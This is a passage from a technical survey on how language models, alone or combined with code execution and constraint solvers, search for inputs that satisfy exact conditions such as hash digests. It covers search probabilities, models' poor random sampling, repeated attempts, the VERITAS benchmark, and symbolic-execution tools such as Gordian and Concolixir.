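Sun and colleagues tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, the models got 69.4% of the easy tasks right on average, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. These averages support the benchmark's division into levels as a whole, but they cover all 18 sets, most of which don't involve hashing. One premise of HashEnv's design is that models have memorised the easy digests, and the averages can't confirm that.

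The models used tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, but some models then also skipped necessary ones. Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Given one task that the model could do alone and one that it couldn't, the probe rated the second as more likely to fail 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's internal state already indicates when it needs a tool, but the model fails to act on that information.

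This conclusion is less secure for hashes than it looks from the probes' scores. The word "CUSTOM" in a question marks it as hard-level, so a probe could get those questions right without detecting anything about what the model remembers. On medium tasks alone, the probes still ranked 83% to 91% of pairs correctly, but they could have done this by telling different kinds of task apart, such as hashes from calendar questions. Recognising that one SHA-1 digest is in memory and another isn't would be a much finer distinction, and scores pooled over many kinds of task don't show whether models can make it.

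### Nobody has proved that hashes are hard to reverse

Preimage resistance is an assumption, because no one has proved that any function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Such a proof would settle P versus NP, since a proposed preimage is quick to check. Wu and colleagues describe hash constraints as "computationally irreducible", but their argument that an agent must go through the whole list depends on this assumption.

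Cryptographers trust a hash function when long efforts to break it have failed. A function can lose one kind of protection before another. For example, they can produce two different inputs with the same MD5 digest, so they advise against using MD5 for digital signatures. Finding an input for a digest that someone else has chosen is harder. Home-made mixing functions have usually not faced long efforts to break them, so a few models' failure to reverse one is poor evidence that it can't be reversed.

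AI could change how much confidence these assumptions deserve. In July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that AI might undermine all the hard problems cryptography relies on, but that in the best case people would gain real confidence in the problems they had identified (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green was writing mainly about public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He also mentioned "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which public-key cryptography is impossible but some functions are still infeasible to reverse. In that world, hash conditions could remain as hard to satisfy as people now assume.

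Two announcements in late 2026 are relevant to assumptions of this kind. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a time bound for the new algorithm that still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that their researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name an algorithm or mention hash functions.

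## Testing many candidates

A solver that can't work backwards from the required result can still propose candidates and run the verifier on each one until one passes. This requires only a supply of candidates and a verifier fast enough to run many times, not an understanding of what the computation does or why a candidate failed.

A program of a few lines can run this loop for the mod-97 condition. It would work just as well with a calculation that nobody understands in place of the squaring. Some software-testing tools use the same loop, with a language model generating the inputs.

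The loop is less useful when there is no solution. If the required remainder is 11 instead of 42, a program can show that no value works by checking all 97, but it can never show this by drawing values at random, however long it runs.

### How many trials a search takes

The formula behind pass@k also applies to candidates. If each of T independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

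1 − (1 − p)^T.

The first success comes after 1/p trials on average.

In the mod-97 example, a solver might draw from the values 0 to 96 and let the verifier reject those that are too small. Only 91 works, so p is 1/97. If the solver can draw the same number again, it needs 97 trials on average, with a 50% chance of success within 67 trials and a 95% chance within about 290. If it crosses off each number it has tried, 91 is equally likely to come up on any trial from the 1st to the 97th, so the average is (1 + 97)/2 = 49 trials. Drawing only from the 76 numbers above 20 lowers the averages to 76 trials with repeats and 38.5 without.

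A condition on a cryptographic hash might fix 16 bits of the digest. Those bits have 2^16 = 65,536 possible combinations, and a good hash function produces each about equally often, so the probability p that a candidate meets the condition is about 1/65,536.

| Guesses | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 65,536 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 95% |

A program that hashes 65,536 different inputs still fails to meet a 16-bit condition 37% of the time, because some 16-bit values come up several times and others not at all. Each further bit in the condition doubles the average number of guesses. To match a complete 128-bit MD5 digest, a program testing a billion candidates per second would need about 10^22 years on average.

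### Guesses that a model writes

These calculations assume random draws, but language models are poor at producing them. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated how likely each number was from the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, without collecting samples. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, the instruction-tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b, which has had extra training to follow requests, gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Getting any other number would take about 2,500 calls on average. Before instruction tuning, the same model was slightly less likely to give 17 than a uniform random draw would be.

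Ansari compared 15 such pairs of models, and the tuned version's choices were less uniform in every pair. Tuned models almost never chose the first or last number of a range, and with a range of 1 to 100 they almost never chose a multiple of 10. The numbers they chose most often differed between models. If the solution to a problem were 30, repeatedly asking one of these models for a random guess might never produce it.

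Larger models also give some answers far more often than others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. At that rate, 100 calls would produce at most 23 different numbers on average, compared with 63 if every number were equally likely. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more likely, helps only to a limited extent. Jang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split between two answers on one task, but the service allows at most 2.

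Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When the models produced each of 1,000 numbers in a separate call, none passed the statistical test for the uniform distribution, and ten of the 11 failed on every distribution. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, where they could take the earlier numbers into account, and the best model passed on 40% of the distributions.

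*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that when tuned models list ten random numbers, they repeat themselves less often than a random process would. Although this makes them worse random number generators, it helps in a search because testing the same candidate twice wastes a trial.

### Guesses that a program makes

A model with access to code execution can avoid these problems by writing a program that generates the candidates. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) compares numbers written by models with numbers from Python's standard random function. Python's numbers had the expected spread, while the models kept repeating a few values at every temperature.

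The program is also far faster than the model. An ordinary computer can test 65,536 candidates against a hash condition in about a second. A model that spent ten tokens on each candidate would write 655,360 tokens just to list them. If it also computed the hashes itself, at the 196 calls per MD5 digest in Pai and Xian's experiment, it would need about 12.8 million calls.

Mathematicians have used this division of labour on open problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. The higher-scoring programs become the starting point for the next rewrites. A program could construct a mathematical object directly, but for most problems the researchers used a "search mode", which gave each program a fixed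 time, such as 100 seconds, to look for an object better than the best so far. A program written in one slow call to the model could therefore test millions of candidates.

Even a cheap model can be good enough to write such searches. On one problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a more expensive one, but running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the best published result and cost a few dollars in total. It could not find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem.

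Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when a score improves smoothly as candidates get better, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. An exact condition that returns only yes or no provides no such score. A model can still write a program that tries candidates quickly, but if two programs both fail, the evaluator's results don't show which came closer.

### When a model's proposals beat uniform guessing

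Speed matters less if the model can make good proposals. A uniform guesser has a 1 in 97 chance of solving the mod-97 condition on its first try. A model that subtracts 6 and looks for square roots of 36 may have a chance close to 1. If each proposal is right with probability p, the model needs 1/p proposals on average, however many candidates there are.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, call 1/p the "effective" search size. Their models had to find a short program that fitted a set of strings labelled yes or no. Even a ten-character program, written in an alphabet of 128 characters, could be any of about 10^21 strings, so blind guessing would be hopeless. The model saw 100 examples and proposed up to five programs, and the researchers kept the one that did best on another 100.

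With tools, GPT-5 found programs that were right on all new test inputs in 10 of 13 tasks. In one of these tasks, the label depended on whether ten unknown positions in a string of 100 bits contained an even or odd number of 1s. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions, but GPT-5 may not have relied on guessing, because linear algebra can recover the positions from the examples. Without tools, its program did no better than chance on this task.

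In another task, the label came from the parity of a SHA-256 digest, and GPT-5's program was right on 50.1% of the test inputs, which is also chance level. The task didn't require finding a preimage, only writing a short program to compute the label, and the second set of examples would have confirmed the correct program immediately. But the labels look random, so the examples didn't make that program seem more likely than others.

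When the condition is on the digest itself, a model can't improve its odds by favouring some candidates over others. If nothing else is known about the solution, every untested candidate matches 16 required bits with the same probability, 1/65,536. Let q(x) be the probability that the model proposes candidate x. The chance that its first proposal succeeds is the sum of q(x)/65,536 over all candidates, which is always 1/65,536 because the q(x) add up to 1. The number a model proposes most often is therefore as good a first guess as any other. Near misses don't indicate where to look next, so the model lowers its odds only by proposing a number it has already tested.

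On structured problems, a model's advantage over random search may depend on what it learns from earlier trials. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) describes a search for numerical versions of operations such as taking a gradient, which must keep certain exact properties of the originals. The verifier accepted 55.0% of the model's proposals when the model received detailed measurements of its earlier ones, compared with 13.3% for uniform random search. When the model had no record of its earlier proposals, the acceptance rate was 16.7%, which was not significantly better than random.

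The model seems to have used the feedback to learn which kinds of proposal tend to succeed, rather than to repair particular failures. After a failed proposal, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised versions (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh attempts (45%), though these samples are small.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

The loop can also rerun a model on the whole problem, with a new chain of thought each time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* on SWE-bench Lite, a set of tasks that require fixing bugs in real software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%.

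The increase is large, but much smaller than the formula would predict for tasks of equal difficulty. If every task had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would solve 99% of them within 27 attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) explains the difference with results from competition mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in 27% of its attempts, which would give a pass@10 of 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The actual value was 61%, because 44 of the 128 problems were so hard for the model that ten attempts rarely solved them.

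Switching to another model may not help much either. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems were correlated at 0.80, so the two models tended to fail on the same problems.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports the same pattern on 290 difficult mathematics problems with known answers. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains.

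The researcher then picked ten problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times, without success. This doesn't show that GPT-5 can't solve them. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve the problem in one of 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. If all ten problems were like this, the 1,000 extra attempts would still have a 38% chance of producing no solution.

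More attempts help only if the solver can recognise a correct one. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems given enough attempts, but choosing the most common answer was right for only about 43%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap on hard geometry problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of a learned method for choosing among the answers stayed at about 38%.

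Iyengar gives a formula for what an unreliable verifier costs. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the solver submits the first accepted answer from N attempts, that answer is correct with probability

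(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With enough attempts, the verifier will almost certainly accept some candidate, but more attempts don't change a/s, the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct. If 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, the chance of success can't exceed about 50%. With the same verifier, the limit for the 16-bit hash condition would be about 0.15%, because correct candidates are so rare that the solver would nearly always stop at a wrong one.

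With an exact verifier, f is 0 and τ is 1, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N. In an exact-input problem, running the condition itself gives an exact check, but a model's own written arithmetic does so only if it has no mistakes.

### Listing the candidates first

Candidates were easy to generate in the examples so far. VERITAS, a benchmark from June 2026, however, asks agents to find an item on the web whose name or other detail has a given MD5 digest, and most of the work is collecting candidates to test.

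If there are N items and m of them match, an agent that goes through them in random order has to look at (N + 1)m/(m + 1) on average before it has found every match. To see this, imagine the items in a row. The m matches divide the N − m other items into m + 1 groups: those before the first match, those between matches, and those after the last. By symmetry, each group contains (N − m)/(m + 1) items on average. The agent can skip only the group after the last match, so it has to look at

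N − (N − m)/(m + 1) = (N + 1)m/(m + 1).

Finding the only match among 97 items takes 49 checks on average, as in the mod-97 example. In a list of 200 items, finding every match takes an average of 100.5 checks if there is one match, 160.8 if there are four and about 189 if there are 16. With many matches, finding them all takes nearly as much work as checking the whole list.

An agent that lists only T of the N items may miss some matches. The first match is on its list with probability T/N. If it is, the second is there with probability (T − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. When the number of matches, m, is small compared with T, these fractions are almost equal, so the chance of listing every match is approximately (T/N)^m. An agent that lists 150 of 200 items has a 75% chance of finding the match if there is only one, but only about a 32% chance of finding them all if there are four.

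Wu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro on the simplest kind of task, where all the items come from one source:

| Matches to find | Tasks solved | (T/N)^m with T/N = 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | below 0.001% |

Wu and colleagues say that the results match their formula, but the measured rates fall far more slowly than they would if every run covered the same share of the items. They also offer a better explanation, that some runs list every item and others list only some. A run with a complete list succeeds however many matches there are, and Gemini 3 Pro had the same 22.1% success rate when it had to list all the items. The incomplete runs must also differ widely in how much they cover, because if they all covered the same share, the overall success rate would be about 28% for two matches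 and 22% for four, which is still below the measured rates.

The harder tiers, which combine several searches or require a detail about each item, allow a comparison with the formula for repeated attempts. The third column below shows what four independent attempts would achieve if all the tasks in a tier were equally hard:

| Model and tier | One attempt | Four attempts, if equally hard | Four attempts, measured |
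|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Medium | 27.5% | 72.4% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, Hard | 25.5% | 69.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5, Extra Hard | 20.0% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Medium | 18.8% | 56.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hard | 21.9% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Extra Hard | 3.3% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

As in mathematics and programming, extra attempts mostly succeeded on tasks the model could already solve. An agent that relies on the same incomplete source on every attempt will miss the same items.

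The agents could compute the hashes with Python, so the failures most likely came from incomplete lists of candidates. In a successful run, the agent had to identify one of Google's models on Hugging Face. It requested the list of models through the site's API, hashed every name, and found the match, "google/electra-base-generator".

In a failed run, the agent had to identify four of Google's most popular software projects. It took six names from search results and web pages, found no match among them, and gave up. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the short list. But in the published record of the run, the four digests in the agent's code are not the four in the question. With those digests, even a complete list would have produced no match. The researchers don't report how often each kind of error occurred, so missing items may not explain every failure.

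The rules of the test also made incomplete lists harder to correct. Each agent could run Python only once per attempt and then had to answer from the data it had already collected. Wu and colleagues set this limit because an agent could otherwise keep searching and checking until it found a match, which would make the task easier than an ordinary request to list everything. If none of the digests matched, the agent could tell that something was wrong, but it could not extend the list and check again.

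## Combining models with code execution and constraint solvers

The agents in VERITAS could run Python only once per attempt. Software testers can run a program as often as they like, and they also have tools that calculate which inputs will make it follow a particular path. These tools do exact logic and arithmetic, which language models do unreliably, but a single call to a library function can stop them. Language models can often describe what such a function does, so researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work between the models and the tools.

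### Finding an input by calculation

The following program takes two whole numbers, a and b:

```
c = 2*a + b
if a < 10: return "too small"
return "found" if c == 31 else "missed"
```

A tester who wants the result "found" could try pairs of numbers at random. *Symbolic execution* instead runs the program on unknowns in place of concrete values. After the first line, c is not a number but the expression 2a + b. To get past the second line, a must be at least 10. To return "found" on the third, 2a + b must equal 31. The path condition for this route is therefore

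a ≥ 10 and 2a + b = 31.

The tool passes this condition to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which might return a = 10 and b = 11. The solver combines plain logic (and, or, not) with rules, called theories, for particular kinds of data, such as whole numbers or strings of bits.

A solver can also prove that a route is impossible. If the third line also required b to be greater than 11, 2a + b would be at least 32, so no whole numbers would work. But the proof is valid only if the solver's rules match the machine's arithmetic. In Java, ordinary integers wrap around after 2,147,483,647, so the program would return "found" for a = 2,147,483,647 and b = 33.

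Many tools alternate between ordinary runs and symbolic reasoning, a method called *concolic* execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The tool runs the program on some input, records the conditions along its path, reverses one, and has a solver find an input that follows the new path. If the first input is a = 0 and b = 0, the example returns "too small". Reversing a < 10 might give a = 10 and b = 0, which returns "missed". Reversing the last condition as well gives a = 10 and b = 11.

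A program may have too many possible paths to examine, even when a solver can handle every condition. Each branch can double the number of paths, and a loop adds another path for every possible number of repetitions.

### What stops a solver

In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) collected 12 kinds of code that cause trouble for symbolic execution tools. For each kind, they wrote small programs containing a "logic bomb", a harmless piece of code that runs only under a particular condition. A tool that finds an input that triggers the bomb can handle that kind of difficulty, at least in a simple case.

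Arithmetic is one source of difficulty for constraint solvers. The first line of the example only multiplies an unknown by a fixed number. If it multiplied a by b, the condition would be non-linear and much harder to solve. No algorithm can solve every equation of this type in whole numbers. Sines and cosines are harder still for most solvers, and rounding complicates the problem further. In one logic bomb, a number i divided by 70 must differ from 0.1 and also equal a variable that the program has set to 0.1. These conditions contradict each other in exact arithmetic, but i = 7 satisfies both because the program stores its variables with fewer digits than the 0.1 in the comparison.

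Hash functions overwhelm solvers in a different way. SHA-1 applies 80 rounds of bitwise operations, and Xu and colleagues write that symbolic execution tools generally cannot handle such functions. Some tools set the affected part of the input aside and search for it by trial and error. In the published SHA-1 bomb sample, the hashed value depends on a single character of the input. A program could test all 256 possible characters almost instantly, so triggering this bomb would not show that a tool had found a way to reverse SHA-1.

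Library calls are a more ordinary obstacle, because a symbolic execution tool can reason about a function only if someone has described it in terms a solver can use. In *PALM*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Symbolic PathFinder, an established Java tool, on short programs. For 49 of them, it could not produce any complete path condition because it lacked descriptions of common operations such as splitting a text into words. The paper gives this share as 34.3%, although 49 of the 124 programs in its benchmark would be almost 40%.

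In Python, the tool may stop tracking the unknowns altogether. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026) explain in *Concolixir* that a library function may accept a symbolic value and return a plain one. If the first line of the example called such a function, the tool would record that c is 20 when a is 10 and b is 0, but not how c depends on a and b. It could not then give the solver a useful condition for the third line.

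### A model in the solver's place

One approach is to use a language model without a solver. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool for C. They gave it 80 short programs together with KLEE's output files and tested it on 20 others. KLEE writes one set of files for each route through a program. GPT-4o produced the right number of sets for 4 of the 20 programs and identified the route with the most conditions for 4, which is the basis for the reported accuracy of about 20%. It got both right for only three programs. KLEE found 1,002 routes through one 15-line program, for which GPT-4o predicted 12.

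The experiment is weak evidence about exact-input problems. Feng and colleagues compared the numbers of files and conditions but did not run the programs on the inputs that GPT-4o wrote, so some of those inputs may have worked. Listing every path through a program also takes much more work than finding an input for one path.

Luo and colleagues' tool, ConcoLLMic, gives models a similar role but more help. A model first adds logging statements to the source code so that each run records its route. One agent reads the record and writes a condition for a new route, in ordinary language, code or a solver's notation. Another agent looks for an input that meets the condition, and the tool runs the program on it. The agents can call an SMT solver and other software, so the model doesn't have to do all the calculations itself.

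Stating a condition in words can make it far shorter. Luo and colleagues give the example of a program that takes two decimal numbers and uses a loop to count the steps between them, where each step goes to the next number the computer can store. Its bug appears only if the numbers are at most 20 steps apart. The numbers 1.00 and 1.00001 are 84 steps apart, so the loop runs 84 times and a conventional tool ends up with hundreds of conditions. ConcoLLMic summarises these in one sentence, which says that the two numbers must have few others between them. The pair 1.00 and 1.000001, which are 8 steps apart, would satisfy this. A special version of KLEE can also find the bug, but it took more than ten months to develop.

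Luo and colleagues measured *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that runs on at least one input the tool generates. On a collection of real programs, ConcoLLMic covered 115% to 233% more code than conventional symbolic execution tools. It also found 11 previously unknown bugs. According to the tool's project page, *ConcoLLMic* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it covered over 230% more code in about four hours than KLEE did in 48. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) also presents models as an alternative way to reason about code, using prompts in ordinary language.

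ConcoLLMic did much worse when Bouras and Mechtaev compared it with their own tool. On FDLibM, a library of mathematical functions, it covered at most 31.1% of the code, while KLEE covered up to 70.2%. They attribute this to the code's long chains of conditions on decimal numbers, which a model's general understanding of a program is not precise enough to handle. ConcoLLMic also fell behind KLEE on three of four programs that read structured text, largely because some functions were too long for the model to copy out with logging statements, and the affected files then counted as having no coverage. Those scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a model solves conditions. In both papers, the researchers chose the test programs and their own tool came out ahead.

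### A model that proposes inputs

A model can also be useful without solving the path condition reliably, as long as something checks the inputs it proposes. PALM, a tool by Wu and colleagues, lists the routes through a Java program and writes each as a separate small program. It turns every decision along the route into an assertion, a statement that stops the program if it is false. The model proposes an input that should satisfy all the assertions, and PALM runs the small program on it. If an assertion fails, PALM reports which one to the model, which can try again, up to five times in total.

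For example, one path through a palindrome checker requires a string whose first and last letters match but whose second and second-to-last letters differ. The string "abca" works, but "ab" fails because its first and last letters differ.

Wu and colleagues compared PALM with simply asking the same model for test inputs. The table gives the number of routes covered across the 124 programs, averaged over five runs, and the cost:

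| Model | Routes, asked directly | Routes, with PALM | Cost, asked directly | Cost, with PALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 491.5 | 663.0 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| o3-mini | 624.6 | 775.8 | $0.63 | $8.52 |
| o4-mini | 811.6 | 746.2 | $0.74 | $6.14 |

With o4-mini, the direct request covered more routes at about an eighth of the cost, partly because PALM examines at most 50 routes per program. Repeated attempts also help stronger models less. Four more attempts increased the number of routes covered by 14.2% with GPT-4o mini but by only 0.5% with o3-mini, which usually found a suitable input on the first attempt or not at all.

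Concolixir, the Python tool by Chen and colleagues, uses an SMT solver to direct the search. Before the search starts, a model reads the source code and proposes a few inputs. The solver works through the path conditions as usual, and the tool calls the model again only if the solver returns no answer or the search has stopped reaching new code. The tool runs every input the model proposes and records the conditions along its path, which the solver can use to explore further.

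If a function checks that a text follows a complicated format and then branches on several simple conditions about its contents, a solver may be unable to construct any text that passes the check. A language model can easily write one, and the solver can then vary it to cover the branches.

Chen and colleagues tested 119 functions. These are the average percentages of lines covered:

| Functions | Solver alone | Model's first inputs alone | Concolixir |
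|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the test | 84.6 | 81.7 | 93.2 |
| 22 from real libraries | 57.0 | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| 75 chosen automatically from two libraries | 61.7 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| All 119 | 64.0 | 74.1 | 78.5 |

The figures in the last row are one to two points lower than the three groups would imply, but the differences between the approaches are nearly the same either way. Most of Concolixir's advantage over the solver seems to come from the model's first inputs. In the largest group, those inputs alone did almost as well as the whole system. Concolixir also gets some extra runs after its main search ends, but the solver alone does not.

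Two of the functions belong to a category for hashes and encodings. One checks a payment card number, including its Luhn digit. Luhn's rule is simple arithmetic, which suits a solver, and the solver alone covered every line of the function. The model's first inputs alone covered 91.1%. The other function decodes base64, a common way of writing any data as plain text that anyone can reverse, and then classifies the contents. The solver alone covered 54.5% of its lines, the model's first inputs covered 75.5%, and Concolixir covered 84.5%. Neither function contains a cryptographic hash, so Concolixir's 30-point gain over the solver on the base64 function does not show whether it can find preimages.

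Adding the model made the results clearly worse for three functions that the solver alone had fully covered in 0.6 seconds or less. Coverage fell to 86.7% for a function that classifies body mass index, 87.5% for one that calculates shipping rates, and 77.0% for one that checks access permissions. The model's plausible but incomplete inputs changed the order in which the solver explored the program, so the search used up its fixed number of steps before reaching some of the code.

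All these results come from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a small model that was almost two years old when the paper appeared. The evaluation took 1,190 runs and cost $1.63. A current model would probably write better inputs, but adding a solver might not help it any more than it helped GPT-4o mini, because the solver has less left to find if the first inputs already reach most of the code. Similarly, o4-mini did better without PALM.

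### A model that writes code for the solver

In Bouras and Mechtaev's tool, Gordian, the model writes code instead of inputs. Gordian uses KLEE to build the path condition and an SMT solver to solve it. Only for fragments the solver can't handle does the model write "ghost code", which helps the solver without changing what the program does. Ghost code may be an inverse that calculates backwards from a required result, a simpler substitute for the fragment, or a set of typical shapes for linked data, such as a chain or a ring.

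The branch from a mathematical library mentioned at the start, which needs sin(x)·cos(x) to be negative and x to be at least 2 in absolute value, shows how an inverse helps:

1. Gordian replaces the sine and cosine with two unknowns, s and c. The solver only has to make s·c negative and might choose s = 10 and c = −1.
2. No angle has a sine of 10. The model's inverse code therefore searches for the x whose sine and cosine come closest to these values, which is about 1.67.
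3. This x is too small, so an optimiser picks the nearest value that is allowed, 2.0.
4. The sine of 2.0 is about 0.909 and the cosine about −0.416. Their product is negative, and a run of the original program confirms that x = 2.0 reaches the branch.

An inverse can also search by trial and error. For example, the model's inverse for the mod-97 condition tries the numbers from 0 upwards.

Because the solver still handles the rest of the program, it can combine requirements from different parts of the code. Bouras and Mechtaev report that in this example ConcoLLMic could find an x with the right sine and cosine but missed an earlier check on the size of x, which the program performs by manipulating the bits of x.

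They compared the tools on 53 programs from the LogicBombs collection. Three versions of KLEE, without a language model, triggered 17 to 21 of the bombs, or 32% to 40%. The other two tools did better with all three models:

| Model | Bombs triggered by ConcoLLMic | Bombs triggered by Gordian | Tokens used by ConcoLLMic | Tokens used by Gordian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 50 | 4.03 million | 0.30 million |
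| GPT-5 | 33 | 49 | 2.14 million | 0.32 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 45 | 3.04 million | 0.33 million |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gordian triggered every bomb that any other tool triggered, plus nine that none of them did. ConcoLLMic used about 7 to 13 times as many tokens as Gordian because it needs a model throughout the search, while Gordian calls one only for the difficult fragments.

Gordian's success doesn't mean that its models write correct inverses reliably. Bouras and Mechtaev examined 100 attempts at inverting fragments of these programs, leaving out responses that were cut off or unreadable:

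| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Produced an input that reached the required route | 45 |
| Seemed plausible, but the search did not settle on an input | 18 |
| Ran, but was not an inverse or a usable approximation | 22 |
| Ran, but returned its result in an unusable form | 8 |
| Did not compile, or failed when it ran | 7 |

Fewer than half of the attempts led to a working input. But Gordian can try again, and it has two other kinds of ghost code for fragments that are hard to invert. An inverse also doesn't have to be exact. In the sine example, it only had to give a starting point from which the solver and optimiser could reach a valid x.

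Gordian also did best on FDLibM, covering 83% to 90% of the code. But it inverts only one difficult fragment per route, and works best when the difficulty is in a small part of the program that the model can identify.

### Numbers for the solver, objects for the model

NeuroTestGen uses an SMT solver to look for inputs for code paths that depend only on numbers, and a language model for paths that involve objects, library calls or complex operations on text. In *NEUROTESTGEN*, Zhang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,971 Java methods from 14 projects.

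In one of NeuroTestGen's object-related examples, a branch runs only if a text starts with "A" and a setting refers to a specific object named STRICT. A model can read this from the code and propose the text "Apple" and that object. A second model then traces the program to check the proposal, and if it finds a mistake, the first model tries again. However NeuroTestGen obtains the values, it passes them as guidance to a model that writes the complete test. NeuroTestGen then runs the test and measures its coverage.

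Only 19% of the routes were purely numerical, which limits how much a solver can contribute directly to testing this kind of software. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the solver still handled numerical routes but no model worked out inputs for the others. They also compared both with Panta, an earlier tool that shows a model which routes are still uncovered but has no solver. These are the average percentages of lines covered:

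| Model that writes the tests | Panta | Solver for numerical routes only | Full NeuroTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.88 | 73.45 | 75.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.68 | 92.35 | 92.91 |

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the method. The full system covered only 1.2 percentage points more than Panta with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 5.0 points more with the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model writing tests can often choose suitable objects and values without a separate step to work them out. The full system also had less room to improve on Panta with the stronger model, because Panta already covered more than 90% of lines.

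These small gains are consistent with Gordian's large ones on LogicBombs. Xu and colleagues designed each LogicBombs program to depend on something that is difficult for symbolic execution. In the Java projects, such conditions may guard only a small share of the code, so solving them would have little effect on average coverage.

### Running every input on the original program

All of these tools except the imitation of KLEE run the inputs they generate. When a model proposes an input, one mistake in its reasoning can send the program down a different path, and only running the program shows which path it takes. Zhang and colleagues' second model may catch such a mistake, but it traces the program in text rather than running it and can make errors of its own.

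Even when a solver makes no mistake, its answer also needs checking because it applies to a description of the program. NeuroTestGen skips loop bodies when it builds conditions, so the solver may return values without accounting for what happens inside a loop. Gordian prompts a model to write a simplified substitute that replaces calls to cryptographic functions with a stand-in. The solver may then find an input that satisfies the stand-in, but the real function would almost certainly return a different result. If the program requires a particular digest, only running the original code will reveal the failure.

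In an exact-input problem, the original program verifies each candidate input, so a wrong inverse or a careless guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false solution. This is why tools can use models that make frequent mistakes.

Running the program can't correct the error of missing an input that exists. If Gordian finds no solution using an approximate inverse, the execution path may still be possible. The same is true when a model fails five times in PALM. A solver with an exact description of the program can prove that no input works, as with the requirement that b be greater than 11. Concolixir therefore never relies on the model to decide whether a path is possible.

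### Coverage without the required result

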